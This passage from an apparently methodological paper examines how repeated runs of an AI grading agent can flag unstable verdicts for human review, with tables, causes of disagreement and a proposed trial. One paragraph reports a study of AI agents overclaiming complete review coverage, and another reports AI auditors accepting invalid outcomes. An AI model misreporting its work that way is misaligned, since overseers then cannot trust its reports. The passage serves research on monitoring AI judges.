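Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, which used labels on pairs that people would keep disagreeing about. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked almost as well. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs, so the ignorance estimate depended mainly on how many labels each pair already had. The advantage over total uncertainty also disappeared when each rule was limited to fewer pairs.

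Lail tested predicted distributions of human answers, not repeated runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether split verdicts reflect ignorance, disagreement or both. The rule that did almost as well, choosing the items with the fewest human labels, is also little help to a team that is just starting to check an agent's verdicts, because all the items are tied if none has a label yet.

### What three runs can detect

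For k independent runs, the introduction's three-run formula for the chance of a split verdict becomes 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table shows how often different numbers of runs reveal an unstable verdict.

| Chance that one run passes the item | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 63% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
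| 99% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An item that passes 90% of the time gets a split verdict in only 27% of three-run gradings. If the correct verdict is FAIL, the team will usually accept a wrong PASS without review. Ten runs raise the chance of a split to 65%, but if the agent misreads the item every time, more runs won't produce a split.

Running the agent more times also sends more correct verdicts to the reviewer. Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, the agent grades each of 920 correctly in 98% of runs, is equally likely to give either verdict on each of another 40, and always gets the remaining 40 wrong.

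| Items sent to a person | Usually correct | Evenly balanced | Always wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any split in 3 runs | 54 | 30 | 0 | 84 |
| Any split in 10 runs | 168 | 40 | 0 | 208 |
| At least 2 runs on each side out of 10 | 15 | 39 | 0 | 54 |

With ten runs, the reviewer receives ten more evenly split items, but also 114 more that the agent usually gets right. Ignoring a single dissenting run solves most of this problem and leaves the reviewer with fewer items than the three-run rule, but that run may have found a fault that the other nine missed. A team with a limited budget could start with the most evenly split items and then look at lone FAILs that cite specific new evidence.

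### Choosing a response that fits the cause

Having a reviewer decide every split item isn't always the best use of their time. The team can first compare the files the agent opened and the reasons it gave in each run.

| Cause | What the records show | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Computational noise | The runs use the same evidence and reading, but reach different verdicts on a close call | Run the agent again and take a majority |
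| An unclear item | The reasons rely on different readings of the item | Ask the checklist's author what the item means, rewrite it and grade again |
| Missed evidence | One run cites a file that the others never opened | Inspect the file and decide from its contents |
| Leniency in every run | All the runs give a PASS | Have a person check a sample of unanimous PASS verdicts |

Several causes may apply to the same item. If the verdicts on a close call are still evenly split after more runs, the team has to decide the item or report it as unsettled.

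Looking at many split verdicts together can reveal an unclear definition. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports by AI agents that hadn't finished a review. It decided whether each agent had admitted the gap, left it out or claimed to have checked everything. Over eight runs on identical input, 69 reports received split verdicts. For 43 of these, the runs differed on whether the agent had claimed complete coverage or had only failed to mention the gap. A reviewer who handled those 43 reports separately would have to answer the same question each time, while a clearer definition might settle most of them at once.

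If the runs found different evidence, a majority vote can give the wrong result. Suppose an item in the sarcasm project requires a reason for the 0.3 threshold, and the checklist's author accepts reasons in log files. Two runs never open the log and return FAIL, while the third finds the test results there and returns PASS. The PASS is correct, and a person can confirm this by opening the log. More runs might only add FAILs from agents that missed the log.

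The program by Alfaqeeh and colleagues can help the reviewer find the right file by showing which entry in the result files best matches a number in the paper. If it finds no convincing match, a person still has to look, because annotators could trace an estimated 57% of the numbers the program left unconfirmed in the final test. Treating every unconfirmed number as an error would therefore reject more correct numbers than wrong ones.

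Leniency needs a separate check because it can produce a wrong PASS in every run. This check may take a lot of work. In *ReproBridge* (2026), two people checked 818 outcomes of tasks based on eight machine-learning papers and found 39 invalid. Codex and Claude audited the same outcomes. Codex missed 8 of the invalid ones and Claude missed 15, and each wrongly flagged 4 of the 779 valid ones.

By these counts, a person would have to check about 98 outcomes that Codex had accepted to find one error, or about 53 for Claude. Roughly one in nine of Codex's flags was wrong, and one in seven of Claude's. Checking every FAIL is therefore quick in this case, but the wrong PASS verdicts are more numerous and harder to find. The team could concentrate on work that is more likely to have faults, such as the papers' original code, which produced 33 of the 39 invalid outcomes in *ReproBridge*. The other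 6 came from versions that the researchers had refined to make them easier to reproduce.

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes an AI system for brain-imaging research, reports a random audit of 272 automated verdicts, a fifth of the total. Researchers checked them by hand and confirmed 261. The other 11 differed by one step on a graded scale, and none changed a claim from supported to unsupported or the reverse. As a rule of thumb, if n random checks find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. This limit is about 1% for 272 checks but 10% for 30, so a small audit with no errors is only weak evidence that the error rate is low.

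Unanimous FAILs can also point to a problem, especially when the same item fails for many submissions. In *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce results from 60 research papers. A separate agent looked for criteria that every configuration had failed, even the strongest, and flagged 19 papers for further checks. Experts confirmed that 18 of them had a problem in the original paper, the task or the criteria. But the experts reviewed only the flagged papers, so it is unclear how many problems they would have found in a random selection.

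### A trial of the proposal

To test the proposal, researchers could have an agent grade a large set of projects three times, then ask experts to grade separate random samples of the split and unanimous items. The experts would receive the items in mixed order, without the agent's verdicts or reasons. If they knew an item had a split verdict, they might look harder for a fault.

If the error rate were 20% on split items and 10% on unanimous ones, the researchers would need about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a tenth of the items split, the agent would have to grade about 2,000 items to find 200 split ones. That is about 25 papers with checklists as long as those in *Into the Unknown*, though more papers would be better because verdicts on the same paper aren't independent.

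At least three experts should grade each item independently. If they disagree on an item, the researchers can report it as unsettled instead of automatically counting the agent's verdict as an error. The researchers can also compare each expert's verdicts with the others' to see how much agreement to expect from a competent human on the same items.

This comparison can be biased, as *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes for judges of software work. If researchers use the same human ratings to select contested items and to measure human agreement on them, the humans will look unusually inconsistent. A judge whose ratings played no part in the selection then has an unfair advantage. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place, the human could gain the same apparent advantage. They suggest dividing the raters into two groups, one to identify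 the contested items and the other to compare with the judge.

The researchers would then compare several methods of choosing the same number of items for review, such as 100. One method would choose split items, another would choose at random from all items, and a third might choose a mix of split items and unanimous PASS verdicts. For each method, they would count the errors that the reviewers corrected and estimate how many remained. The proposal would have little value if split items contained no more errors than random ones, or if the experts couldn't agree on most of the split items.

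Because the trial deliberately includes many split items, its results need weighting. Suppose split items make up half of the experts' sample but only a tenth of all items. If the error rate is 20% on split items and 10% on the rest, the overall rate is 11%, not the unweighted 15%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) develops a more general version of this design, in which AI judges rate everything and humans rate a planned sample. It also gives a method for calculating how many human ratings a study needs, based on how well the AI ratings predict them.

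The trial should record the reviewers' time as well as the number of items. In the data that Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed, GPT-6-Astra gave split verdicts on 1,068 of 10,638 items over four runs, or about eight per paper. At six minutes per item, roughly the pace of the human graders in the MechEvalAgent study, eight items would take 48 minutes and a full checklist of 79 would take nearly eight hours. But a reviewer who decides only eight items still has to understand the paper and find the relevant files, so the time saved could be much smaller than this suggests.
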